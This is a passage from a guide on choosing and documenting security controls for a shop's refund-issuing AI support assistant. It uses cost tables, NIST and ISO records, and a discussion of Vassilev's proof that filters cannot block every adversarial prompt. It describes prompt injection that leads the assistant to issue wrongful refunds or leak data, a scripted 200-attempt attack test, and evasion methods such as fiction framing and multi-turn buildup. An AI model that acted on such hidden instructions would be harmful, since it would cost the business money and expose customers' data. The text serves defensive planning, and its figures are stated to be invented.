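That review covers 18 studies that link controls to real incidents, 11 from industry and seven academic. None was a randomised trial. Reducing what attackers can reach was consistently the most effective measure, followed by fast patching. How an organisation implemented a control seemed to matter more than whether it had the control at all. Researchers concentrated on what they could see from outside, such as open network ports, so there is much less evidence on internal measures like access rules and change control. This doesn't mean that internal measures work less well.

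By 2025 most of Marsh's clients had the basic controls, and differences in how fully they used them had become more informative. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) found that each additional 25% of staff computers with software to detect and respond to attacks was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reported that overall use of that software had risen from 82% to 91% in two years. Companies that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. Marsh credits the good habits that rehearsal encourages, though companies that are already careful may be more likely to rehearse.

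In a speech on the tenth anniversary of Cyber Essentials, the UK government said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, and that it could now prove the scheme works. The figure is encouraging, but organisations choose whether to seek certification, so those that do may already have been less likely to claim. For its evaluation of the scheme, the government surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Such a survey can show how the groups differ, but not how the certified organisations would have fared without the scheme.

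Insurers' results also suggest that security controls reduce losses, though this evidence has a similar weakness. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares cyber insurers by loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims. The gap between the best and worst 25% of insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. The paper attributes the gap partly to the controls that some insurers require and partly to their choice of customers, but loss ratios can't separate the two effects.

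### The thinner evidence on controls for AI

There is much less field data on AI. Resilience (2026), a cyber-risk company that sells insurance, found no losses from prompt injection, model exploitation or misuse of AI agents among its clients in the first half of 2026. Phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud accounted for 85.3% of their losses. Without any AI-specific losses, nobody can use these claims to compare clients with and without AI-specific controls.

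Other data suggest that such incidents do happen. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) examines IBM's latest study of 602 breached organisations, in which incidents involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million. Resilience counted losses among its own clients, while IBM interviewed breached organisations and extrapolated the costs, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But together they give the shop little idea of how often to expect an attack.

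IBM (2025) reported that 13% of organisations had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those had no AI access controls. In IBM's 2026 study, 21% had suffered an AI incident, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls (Emerging Europe). The 92% needs to be compared with the share of other organisations that also lacked them. Only 40% of the whole 2026 sample applied access controls to AI. If the two questions measured the same thing, about 32% of the organisations without these controls had an AI incident, compared with 4% of those with them.

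That would be a large difference, but it is based on organisations' accounts of their own failures, and an organisation that has just lost data through an AI system has an obvious reason to call its access controls inadequate. Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach of some kind, so the data can't show how access controls affect the chance of having one. IBM also has a commercial interest because it sells access-management products, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

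The closest field evidence for AC-06 may be Marsh McLennan's signal strength of 2.92 for managing administrators' privileges, which would mean 66% fewer incidents if the control accounted for the whole difference. That figure comes from staff computers, so applying it to the shop's assistant, a language model that issues refunds, would be another argument by analogy. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update on technical safeguards, concludes that the effectiveness of current methods varies by use and remains uncertain overall.

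### Finding the best set for a budget

Suppose the shop has turned its evidence into estimates. Every figure in this example is invented, and all amounts are in thousands of dollars a year. Without any of the five controls it derived from its four attacks, the shop expects to lose 200 to wrongful refunds, 150 to leaks of customers' data, 100 to false entries in the knowledge base and 50 to request floods. An expected loss is an average over good and bad years, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 2,000 counts as 200.

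| Control | Cost | Effect | Loss removed if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | 60 | Removes 70% of refund loss | 140 |
| AC-03, Access Enforcement | 50 | Removes 80% of data loss | 120 |
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | 40 | Removes 30% of refund loss and 20% of data loss | 90 |
| CM-03, Configuration Change Control | 30 | Removes 60% of knowledge-base loss | 60 |
| SC-05, Denial-of-Service Protection | 10 | Removes 80% of flood loss | 40 |

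All five controls would cost 190, and the shop has 150. It has to find the combination that removes the most loss without exceeding the budget, which mathematicians call a knapsack problem, after the hiker who can't carry everything. Where two controls reduce the same loss, the shop multiplies the fractions that each leaves behind. With both AC-06 and SI-10, for example, the remaining refund loss would be:

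200 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42

Five controls allow only 32 combinations, so the shop can check them all in a spreadsheet. The best affordable set, every control except SI-10, costs exactly 150 and removes 360 of the 500 in expected losses.

On these estimates, the shop should leave SI-10 out even if it finds the extra money, because adding it to the other four controls would cost 40 and remove only 24 more in losses, 18 from refunds and 6 from data leaks. AC-06 and AC-03 already deal with most of the losses that SI-10 would reduce. Alone, SI-10 would remove 90 for 40, a better ratio than CM-03's 60 for 30, so buying controls in order of their separate value for money can go wrong. With a budget of 160, that rule would lead the shop to buy SI-10 instead of CM-03 and remove 324, less than it could have removed for 150.

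Multiplying the fractions assumes that each control is equally likely to stop an attack whether or not the other has missed it. SI-10 would add nothing if it stopped only attacks that the other controls also stop, but if it stopped only attacks that they miss, it would add the full 90 and easily justify its cost. The best set for a budget of 150 is the same in both cases, but if the budget grew to 190, the shop would want to know how much the controls overlap. It could find out by trying the same test attacks against each control separately.

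The shop should also check how wrong an estimate could be before the choice changed. The 70% for AC-06 is the most important to check, since it accounts for the largest reduction in loss. Without AC-06, the best set is the other four controls, which cost 130 and remove 286. The set with AC-06 but without SI-10 removes 220 + 200e, where e is the fraction of refund loss that AC-06 removes. The two sets remove the same loss when e is 0.33, so SI-10 would replace AC-06 in the best affordable set if AC-06 removed less than 33% of refund loss. If the shop also counted the 20 it would save by buying the cheaper set, that threshold would rise to 43%.

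The shop therefore only needs evidence that the true figure is safely above the threshold, and doesn't need to know whether it is 60%, 70% or 80%. The threshold belongs in the shop's record of why it rejected SI-10.

### Choosing controls as a game

Each extra control doubles the number of combinations, so a spreadsheet soon becomes impractical. *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues* (Léveillé and Jaskolka, 2026) describes a method for longer lists. An analyst starts with a description of the system's assets and the threats to them, then picks out the controls in the catalogue that could help. For each control, the analyst rates its effect on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each asset as none (0), low (0.2), medium (0.5), high (0.8) or very high (0.9). The analyst also enters the control's cost, whether it is mandatory,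 and any other controls it depends on, as managing encryption keys depends on using encryption.

The method combines ratings in the same way as the shop's calculation:

effectiveness(a and b) = 1 − (1 − effectiveness(a)) × (1 − effectiveness(b))

Two medium ratings, for example, combine to 0.75.

The last step is a zero-sum game, in which any gain in protection for the analyst is an equal loss for the attacker. The analyst chooses among combinations of controls that fit the budget and satisfy the dependencies, and the attacker chooses what to damage, such as the integrity of the database. The analyst lists the attacker's probable targets in order of priority, and the software finds the combinations that best protect the top priority. If several protect it equally well, the software uses the next priority to choose among them.

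Léveillé and Jaskolka demonstrate the method on Ravenclaw, a fictional Canadian military system that collects battlefield data from sensors and sends commands to drones. It has seven assets, eight mandatory controls, 39 optional ones and a budget of $950,000. The optional controls can be combined in about 550 billion ways. In the first scenario, the attacker mainly targets the two interfaces, then the processing system and then the database. The software took less than 11 seconds to recommend a set costing $940,000, which included 22 of the optional controls and no physical security.

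In the second scenario, the attacker targets the integrity and availability of the sensors, the drones, the satellite link and the interfaces. The analyst was unsure of some ratings, so the software repeated the calculation for each possibility, which took almost 17 minutes. It found two sets of controls that differ in only one control. Which set applies depends on whether one audit control has a medium or a high effect on the integrity of one interface. The analyst can then see which uncertain ratings affect the result.

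Earlier optimisation methods need probabilities that an attack will happen or that a control will stop it. Léveillé and Jaskolka object that organisations rarely know these probabilities, and the same objection applies to the shop's invented figures. But Léveillé and Jaskolka's own method depends on ratings based on an analyst's judgement, and the arithmetic can make those ratings look far too certain. One sample set for Ravenclaw scores 0.99999 for sensor integrity. Moderately effective controls can together approach certainty only if they fail independently, but one stolen administrator's password might defeat several at once.

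The attacker in this game also doesn't respond to the defences or look for their weakest point. The analyst decides in advance what the attacker wants, so the calculation is closer to optimising against a guess than to a contest. Léveillé and Jaskolka recommend repeating the game with different attackers and budgets, which helps if the analyst thinks of the right attackers.

A bigger problem for the shop would be that the software does not measure losses. It selects the most effective set of controls within the budget, even if the last control costs more than it saves. With a budget of 190, it would add SI-10, which costs 40 and prevents 24 in losses. The software can also handle only about 50 optional controls in practice, which takes roughly an hour. Those 50 are about 17% of Canada's standard catalogue, so someone still has to shorten the list by hand.

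### How much evidence to require

Both calculations require an estimate of how well a control works. For a new AI control, there may be almost no evidence for such an estimate, and people disagree about whether to recommend the control anyway.

A similar dispute over AI regulation has run for several years. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes 17 researchers who want a high standard of evidence for the risks before governments make heavy policy commitments. When California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, he likewise said that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence.

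Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but argue that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies have also used demands for more research to delay regulation. Past success can be misleading too. Engineers neglected warnings before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, partly because nine earlier launches had gone well. By this argument, a shop would make the same mistake if it took Resilience's figure of zero losses as proof that prompt injection is harmless.

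Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because requirements such as risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and expect most to impose a light burden.

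Their argument concerns risks that nobody has yet measured, but a control can also be unproven against a risk that everyone agrees is real. The shop is already sure that hidden instructions can cause wrongful refunds, so a warning about neglected risks doesn't help it judge whether a particular safeguard would prevent enough of those refunds.

The main argument against recommending controls early is that unproven controls use up money that proven ones need. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* gives the example of a rule that companies must fix every software vulnerability within a set number of days. Attackers never exploit about 95% of vulnerabilities, so companies would waste most of the effort. The review concludes that requiring specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from CACR, a research centre at Indiana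 University, describes the same problem in local government. When CACR designed an assessment programme for Indiana's local authorities, it decided that it could not reasonably adopt any existing standard in full.

A well-meant requirement could increase the shop's expected losses. If a regulator or an important client insisted on SI-10 and the budget stayed at 150, the best set of controls that includes it would reduce expected losses by 288 a year instead of 360. The shop would then expect to lose 72 more each year, even though SI-10 does some good.

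Both sides want better data. Casper and colleagues want developers to report serious incidents, and the review suggests a public database of ransomware attacks so that researchers can study which controls helped. Such measures would be a small burden for a large developer, but a small company might struggle even with the paperwork, so it makes sense for larger organisations to bear most of the duty to report.

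When the shop chooses its own controls, it can require more evidence for those that are more expensive or harder to reverse. SC-05 costs 10 and recovers its cost if it removes just a fifth of the flood loss, so an analogy with ordinary websites is probably enough evidence. A system that might stop the assistant from helping many honest customers needs a trial on the shop's own conversations first.

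AC-06 is in between. If it really removed only 20% of refund loss, the shop would be 46 a year worse off than with SI-10, with 26 more in losses and 20 more in costs. A test costing 5 would be cheap by comparison, provided the shop is willing to drop AC-06 if the result is bad.

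## Writing the selection record and keeping it current

The shop has chosen four controls for its support assistant and turned down a fifth, SI-10, which covers input checking. Those decisions depend on estimates, assumptions and a budget, any of which may change, and the people who made the decisions may leave. A selection record lets their successors check the reasoning. For each control the team considered, it gives the decision, the reason and the name of the person who decided.

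### What the record should contain

The shop writes the first four items once, for the whole selection, and the others separately for each control.

| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Scope and assumptions | Which system, attackers and attacks did the team have in mind, and what did it take for granted? |
| Sources and search dates | Which catalogues, taxonomies and reports did the team search, in which editions, and when? |
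| Inclusion rules | What made a control a candidate, and what made a candidate worth adopting? |
| Candidate list | What else could the team have chosen? |
| Decision and reason | Did the team adopt this control, and what settled the matter? |
| Evidence and its grade | Why does the team think the control works, and how strong is that evidence? |
| Decision-maker and interests | Who decided, and what did that person stand to gain or lose? |
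| Dissent | Who disagreed, and why? |
| Remaining risk | What could still go wrong, and who accepted that? |
| Version and review date | Is this the current entry, and when will someone look at it again? |

Search dates help the reader and protect the team from unfair criticism. If the shop searched NIST's publications on 2 November 2026, a reader can see why its list leaves out the draft on attacks against AI agents that NIST released a week later. Without the date, the reader couldn't tell whether the draft came out after the search or the team missed it.

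Teams can easily lose track of rejected controls, since nobody has to build or pay for them. The shop can't write a separate reason for each of the 1,014 entries in SP 800-53, but it can reject some in groups. For example, it could reject the physical controls for data centres because a vendor runs the model. It should still list each control in the group, so that a reader can spot any that the shop needs for its own order database.

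The shop can grade its evidence using the five kinds described earlier, from analogy to randomised trial. The record should list the decision-maker's interests next to their name. For instance, the shop's head of operations pays for controls out of a fixed budget, and so has a reason to find some of them unnecessary.

### What ISO and NIST already require

The Statement of Applicability is the closest thing to a selection record in ISO/IEC 42001. According to ISO 42001 Consultant, an advice website, an organisation must list every control in Annex A, state whether each one applies and why, and note how far it has implemented those that do.

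The requirement comes from clause 6.1.3, on treating AI risks. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*, an organisation must compare the treatments it has chosen with Annex A to make sure it hasn't omitted a necessary control, and must document and justify any control it adds from elsewhere. Annex A is therefore a check on a selection the organisation has already made. An organisation that starts by filling in a template of Annex A reverses this order and may never ask whether it needs a control that Annex A lacks, such as the shop's daily cap on refunds.

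Aona AI's *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability Template* has columns for the control, whether it applies, the justification, the status, an evidence reference and an owner. In a sample entry on logging, a company has logging in place for its customer chatbot and has scheduled it for two internal assistants, so it marks the control "In progress". An auditor could easily check this, but the evidence shows only that the company keeps logs, not that logging prevents harm. The template also has no column for dissent or for the interests of whoever made the decision.

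US agencies select controls as one step in NIST's Risk Management Framework, which runs from categorising a system to authorising and monitoring it. They record the selection in a security plan. According to grokify's *PL*, an online copy of the planning controls in NIST's catalogue, the plan must identify any relevant baseline or overlay, describe the controls in place or planned, and give a rationale for tailoring decisions. A designated official must approve the plan before the organisation carries it out.

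In its guidance on baselines, NIST expects an organisation to account for every control in the baseline it selected and to be able to defend each removal. An organisation may remove a control because it concerns a technology the system doesn't use, such as wireless, or because it would interfere with the organisation's work. It may also remove one because the system differs from those NIST assumed when it wrote the baselines, for example by having only one user. An organisation that substitutes a compensating control has to explain why it couldn't implement the original and how the substitute meets the requirement.

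A reason can fit NIST's categories and still be poor. NIST lists SI-10 among the controls that support only integrity. If the shop had rated integrity low and confidentiality moderate, it could have used that listing to argue for removing SI-10, as long as a risk assessment supported the change. But NIST published the list in 2020, and in an assistant built on a language model, a malicious input can also make the system reveal data. The shop itself estimated that SI-10 prevents some data leaks, so a careful risk assessment should have ruled this reason out.

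Organisations may also skip tailoring. *Step 2 Specify Controls*, guidance from HITRUST, calls NIST's tailoring process "neither prescriptive nor managed" and suggests that usually nothing ensures tailoring happens. HITRUST has its own security framework and so an obvious interest in criticising NIST's process, but the problem is real for readers of the plan. An organisation that adopts a baseline unchanged has no removals to explain, so readers can't tell whether it checked that every control suited the system.

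Neither ISO's Statement of Applicability nor NIST's tailoring rationale has to explain how the organisation chose its catalogue. The Statement takes Annex A as given. For example, the German software company SAP's published *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability* uses Annex A as its benchmark. Under NIST's approach, the organisation names its baseline or overlay, but the controls come from SP 800-53. NIST also recognises a second approach, in which an organisation generates its own selection of controls instead of starting from a baseline, but its guidance on baselines doesn't cover this.

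The choice of catalogue can determine which controls anyone considers. None of the nine groups of controls in Annex A is devoted to access, so the shop could justify every line of a Statement of Applicability without thinking of AC-06, unless it had already found the problem in its own risk assessment. The shop should therefore add a few sentences explaining its choice of catalogue. It might say that it started from SP 800-53 because the catalogue is free and has the detailed access controls needed against its four attacks. It could add that it then searched the AI Controls Matrix for anything on prompt injection, and give the date of the search.

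### An entry for a control the shop chose

The first entry is for AC-06, least privilege. Its figures come from the shop's estimates, updated with test results. Both the estimates and the test are invented. The right-hand column shows how the shop might have filled in the same entry badly.

| Item | Full entry | Poor entry |
|---|---|---|
| Control as applied | The assistant's refund account can act only on the signed-in customer's orders and can pay only the card used for the purchase | AC-06, Least Privilege |
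| Decision | Adopt | Applicable |
| Reason | Hidden instructions could make the assistant refund a stranger's order. The control costs $60,000 a year and should prevent about $132,000 in losses | Industry best practice |
| Evidence and grade | Laboratory test, 16 to 20 November 2026. Of 200 scripted attempts to get a wrongful refund, 150 succeeded without the limits and 51 with them, a 66% reduction | Configuration file |
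| Decision-maker and interests | Head of operations, who pays for controls from a fixed budget. The lead developer, whose team would build the control, gave advice | IT department |
| Dissent | The support manager expects complaints from people returning gifts that someone else ordered. Staff will handle these returns and count them | Blank |
| Remaining risk | Customers may still trick the assistant into wrongly refunding their own orders. The head of operations accepts an expected refund loss of $68,000 a year | Blank |
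| Reopen if | A new test shows a reduction below 43%, the assistant gains another way to move money, or someone gets a refund for a stranger's order | Blank |
| Version and review date | Version 2, 30 November 2026. Version 1 relied on an estimated reduction of 70%. Next review: 1 June 2027 | 2026 |

"Industry best practice" could justify almost any control in the catalogue, including the ones the shop rejected. A reader can't tell which industry the shop meant, which attack it was worried about, or whether it compared the control with anything else. The configuration file would show that the refund account has limits, but an auditor also needs to know what the limits should be. The shop might say an account follows least privilege even if it can refund any customer's order, just because it can't delete one.

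A critic can question specific parts of the full entry. The shop's staff wrote the 200 attempts, and real attackers may be more inventive. The shop also assumed that a 66% fall in successful attempts means a 66% fall in losses, which would be wrong if the 51 attempts that still succeeded were the most expensive ones. A reader who suspects this can ask for the test results and add up the amounts.

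The blank fields would cause trouble later if, say, a new developer wanted to remove the limits because they slow down gift returns. From the full entry, the developer would learn that the support manager had raised the issue and that staff have been counting the cases. The poor entry would show only that somebody in IT once thought the control was good practice.

### An entry for a control the shop rejected

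SI-10 is in the moderate baseline, which the shop has adopted, so the shop has to justify leaving it out.

| Item | Full entry | Poor entry |
|---|---|---|
| Control as applied | Software would check each refund request from the model for a valid order number and an amount no higher than the customer paid | SI-10, Information Input Validation |
| Decision | Reject for now | Not applicable |
| Reason | The control costs $40,000 a year. With AC-06 and AC-03 in place, it would prevent only about $26,000 more in losses | Blank |
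| Evidence and grade | Analogy with checks on ordinary web forms. Nobody has tested how far the control overlaps with AC-06 | Blank |
| Decision-maker and interests | Head of operations, who would exceed this year's $150,000 budget by adding the control to the other four | IT department |
| Dissent | The lead developer thinks the check would stop many of the 51 attempts that got past AC-06 | Blank |
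| Remaining risk | The assistant may refund more than a customer paid. The $68,000 in the AC-06 entry includes this loss | Blank |
| Reopen if | A trial version stops more than half of those 51 attempts, or the shop weakens AC-06 or AC-03 | Blank |
| Version and review date | Version 2, 30 November 2026. The test of AC-06 raised the estimated saving from $24,000. Next review: 1 March 2027 | 2026 |

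"Not applicable" is false as well as vague. SI-10 plainly applies to an assistant that turns customers' messages into refund requests, and the shop rejected it because of the cost. The yes-or-no column in a Statement of Applicability makes this mistake easy, because an organisation that can't enter "applicable, but not worth the money" may tick "no". A reader of the poor entry can't tell whether the control had nothing to act on, another control did the same job, or the shop ran out of money, and so doesn't know whether to check how the assistant is built, test the other control, or look at the budget.

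The threshold of one half in the full entry comes from the shop's estimates. In thousands of dollars a year, SI-10 costs 40 and should prevent 6 in data leaks, so it has to prevent 34 in wrongful refunds to pay for itself. AC-06 leaves an expected refund loss of 68:

(40 − 6) / 68 = 0.5

The lead developer can settle the disagreement by building a rough version of the check and running the 51 attempts through it. If 30 of them fail, the head of operations will have a good case for a bigger budget. If five fail, the shop can keep its decision and cite a laboratory test as evidence instead of an analogy.

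### When to reopen a decision

Scheduled reviews catch slow changes, such as rising costs. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls on organisations to plan periodic reviews and decide how often to hold them. But a dangerous change could come the day after a review, so the shop also needs a list of events that trigger an early review of particular entries.

When a new class of attack appears, the shop should first ask whether its existing controls would limit the harm. A new way of hiding instructions in a photograph, for instance, wouldn't get around a refund account that can act only on the sender's own orders. The shop could keep its AC-06 decision, though it should add the technique to its test. If the attack made the assistant reveal its conversations with other customers, AC-03 might offer no protection, because it covers the order database. The shop would then need to look for new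 candidate controls.

**A new model or tool.** If the vendor replaces the model, the customer limits in the payment software stay the same, but the new model may be easier or harder to fool, so the 66% figure is out of date. Any safeguard that depends on the model following instructions needs retesting before the switch. Adding a tool usually matters more. If the shop let the assistant change delivery addresses, a thief could redirect a television without requesting a refund, which the AC-06 entry doesn't cover.

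In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance on AI agents that act outside their instructions. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. One of its ten practices is to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume its work. For the shop, this would mean switching off refunds after a serious incident and reviewing the relevant entries in the record before switching refunds back on.

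However, the shop shouldn't adopt NIST, NSA and CISA's definition of an incident, which covers only actions that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take. That would exclude a refund that followed a customer's hidden instruction, which is the incident the shop fears most. Near misses matter too. If staff notice by chance that the assistant has approved a $9,000 refund for a phone case, the shop should reopen the SI-10 entry even if they cancel the payment in time.

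The shop's reasons depend partly on other people's publications. To find the affected entries quickly when one of these publications changes, the shop has to record each entry's source, down to the edition and the attack identifier.

### The new attack taxonomy as a trigger

NIST has revised its taxonomy of attacks on AI several times. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was the first draft. NIST marked it obsolete in March 2023, when a successor was available. The next two editions are dated 4 January 2024 and 24 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published updated NIST Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning Threats (NIST.AI.100-2 E2025)*. The latest draft, from Vassilev and colleagues, followed on 9 November 2026. With such irregular gaps, a team that checked once a year on a random date would find a new edition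 six months late on average.

On 9 November, the shop should have opened a note in its record with the draft's title, date, status and new document number. The earlier editions were numbered NIST AI 100-2, but this one is SP 2400-102, so anyone watching only for a new AI 100-2 would have missed it.

For now, the shop should keep the existing identifiers in its citations, such as NISTAML.018 for prompt injection by a user. The March 2025 edition is still the current final version, and NIST may change the draft after comments close on 18 December. The shop should also list the entries that cite these identifiers: AC-03, AC-06, CM-03 and SI-10. SC-05 isn't on that list, because the shop adopted it against plain traffic floods, which are outside the taxonomy.

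Someone should read the draft's new index of attacks on agents straight away, though, because an attack can work before NIST has finished describing it. For each attack, the reader would check whether anyone in the scope statement could use it against an assistant that looks up orders and issues refunds, and which control would limit the damage. If an attack is possible and no control limits it, the shop should look for a control now. If the draft only renames a familiar attack, the shop can wait for the final edition to correct the citation. If the reader finds an attack on the assistant that the draft omits, the shop can tell NIST before the deadline.

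A changed source can also affect the shop indirectly. NIST still names the 2025 edition as a source for its AI overlays, so if the shop later borrows a control from a finished overlay, it should check which edition NIST used.

Even a single edition can change. Vassilev and colleagues replaced the file of the 2025 edition on 1 April 2025 to correct the authors' affiliations and improve the figure descriptions, and NIST announced an error on another page that June. Neither seems important to the shop, but a later change might be. The shop can avoid confusion by keeping a copy of each source and recording the date it was downloaded.

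### Numbering versions and retiring controls

Each change to an entry should produce a new version with a date, a reason and the approver's name. The shop should keep the old text, since an auditor investigating a refund from October needs to know which limits applied then. A simple numbering scheme is enough, such as whole numbers for changes to the decision, reason or evidence, and decimals for corrections of spelling and citations. The test of AC-06 changed its evidence, so that entry went from version 1 to version 2. The test also changed the estimated saving from SI-10, so the SI-10 entry has a second version too, although its decision stayed the same.

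NIST's baselines show how to document small changes. NIST (2020) identifies the superseded edition, dated 29 October 2020, on the baselines' web page. A table in the current edition lists the date, type and page of each correction, along with the old and new wording.

The type is less helpful because NIST labels every correction in the table "editorial", including changes to the notes that give the new location of a withdrawn control. In the October edition, the note for SA-19, on whether components are genuine, referred readers to SR-10, on inspecting systems. NIST corrected this to SR-11 in December, but a reader could already have copied the wrong identifier into a plan. The shop should classify a change by whether it could lead someone to act differently.

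NIST keeps a withdrawn control in its tables, marks it with a W and notes what happened to it, for example that it moved elsewhere or became part of another control. Readers of an old plan can still look up the identifiers in it. The shop should retire its own controls the same way and never reuse their numbers.

Suppose the payment software could not limit the assistant's refunds at first, so an employee approved each one. NIST notes that some compensating controls are needed only until the organisation updates its system, so the shop should set an end condition for the manual approvals from the start. Once the software could enforce the limits, the shop would test them, run both controls together for a few weeks, and then stop the manual approvals. The retired entry would name AC-06 as the replacement and give the date and the test result.

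Before retiring a control, the shop also needs to search the record for decisions that depend on it. It rejected SI-10 partly because AC-06 was in place. If it dropped AC-06 without reading the SI-10 entry, it would have neither control, and part of its reason for rejecting SI-10 would no longer apply. NIST suggests grouping controls that serve a common purpose into "capabilities", partly so that organisations can judge how the absence of one affects the rest. The shop could group AC-06 and SI-10 under preventing wrongful refunds and review them together.

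### What NIST's proof establishes

Apostol Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, wrote the proof that NIST announced in June 2026 in support of continuous monitoring and updating. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns true mathematical statements that can't be proved from a given set of rules. The magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May (Vassilev, 2026).

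The proof concerns a policy that blocks certain prompts and a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. For a blocked prompt x and a number n, Vassilev considers the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", with lengths measured in bits. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because an attacker can always make a harmful prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence.
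2. Only a finite number of algorithms have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for at least one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
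4. The number n appears only once in this program and takes about log₂ n bits to write. The rest of the program has a fixed length, c. When n is large enough, c + log₂ n < n.
5. The program is then shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no algorithm of that length can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

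If c were 1,000 bits and n were 2,000, for example, the program would need only about 1,011 bits.

This version assumes prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. This second version assumes that the policy has far fewer rules than there are possible prompts, and that the system has every algorithm needed to output strings up to the limit. In one of its two cases, the statement is false of every blocked prompt, so the checker's failure to verify it is not a limitation.

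The theorem alone doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. It is about statements that a checker can't prove, and the prompts in it are by definition ones that the policy blocks. A policy that blocked every message would let no attack through, and the theorem would still apply to its checker.

The conclusion about real systems also depends on the premise that no finite set of rules can recognise every disguised attack in human language while still letting useful messages through. Vassilev supports this premise with known techniques, such as presenting a harmful request as fiction or leading up to it over several messages, and cites a public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. This evidence is a good reason to keep updating filters, even without the theorem.

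NIST reports that Vassilev recommends having specialists search constantly for new adversarial prompts, updating the guardrails against the ones they find, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. The proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, and each update can defeat prompts that worked before.

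For the shop, the argument matters most for controls that have to interpret language. If the shop added a filter for malicious messages, it would have to keep testing and updating the filter, because customers can always rephrase. Vassilev also counts limits on tools and approval procedures as guardrails, but some of these can't be bypassed by rewording a prompt. To enforce AC-06, the payment software compares the customer number on the order with that of the person signed in. If the programmers built the comparison correctly, no wording in the chat will change the result.

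A list of controls can therefore stay fixed for some time if the work under each control continues. The shop could keep AC-06 on its list for years while rerunning the 200 attempts every month and adding newly published techniques. If the reduction fell below 43%, the shop would reopen the decision without waiting for the June review.

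## Testing whether another team would choose the same controls

The shop's selection record shows how it chose four controls and why it rejected SI-10, which covers input checking, but not whether other people would have chosen differently. To find out, the shop has to ask a second team to repeat some or all of the work.

### Three ways to repeat a selection

The less the second team receives from the first, the more the test can reveal.

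| Test | What the second team receives | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The same files, rules and judgements | Missing files, changed sources, arithmetic errors, steps that nobody wrote down |
| Reapplication | The same candidates and rules, without the first team's decisions | Vague or contradictory rules, careless reading |
| Fresh start | Only the question, such as "Which controls should protect this assistant for $150,000 a year?" | Dependence on one catalogue, one list of attackers or one way of framing the problem |

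A rerun should give exactly the same result, so any difference means something is wrong. At the shop, someone would open the spreadsheet, recalculate the 32 combinations of controls and expect to select the same four. Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Your ATs to Ts*, link MITRE's attack techniques to safeguards for the software supply chain, meaning the outside code and tools that go into a program. They report in one place that their August 2026 version covers 136 of 203 techniques, and in another that it covers 94, the figure for the previous version. Anyone who repeated the count on the published file would notice the discrepancy.

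When new people reapply the selection rules, they have to rely on what is written because they don't know what the authors meant. Their results would reveal the contradiction in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's entry on human resources, because one person might include those controls and another might exclude them.

A second team starting from scratch will rarely choose an identical list of controls. It might begin with the AI Controls Matrix instead of SP 800-53, or include dishonest employees among the attackers. If it still chooses least privilege, the shop has more reason to trust that choice. If it leaves least privilege out, the teams need to compare their assumptions before either concludes that the other is wrong.

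Language models make it easier to repeat the selection from scratch. *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes asking each of five models to propose security requirements for a simulated network where people practise attack and defence. Their 84 proposals merged into 27 requirements, about three proposals for each. Experts then judged the requirements necessary in 98.5% of ratings. But the models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate teams.

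### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose the shop's lead developer and an outside consultant separately apply the same rules to 50 candidate controls.

| | Consultant includes | Consultant excludes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer includes** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Developer excludes** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 25 | 25 | 50 |

They agree on 35 of the 50, so the observed agreement is 0.70. That sounds respectable, but two people who decided at random would also agree on some controls. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-rater agreement, corrects for this:

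kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The developer included 60% of the candidates and the consultant 50%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would include a control 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5) and both would exclude it 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), so chance agreement is 0.50.

kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

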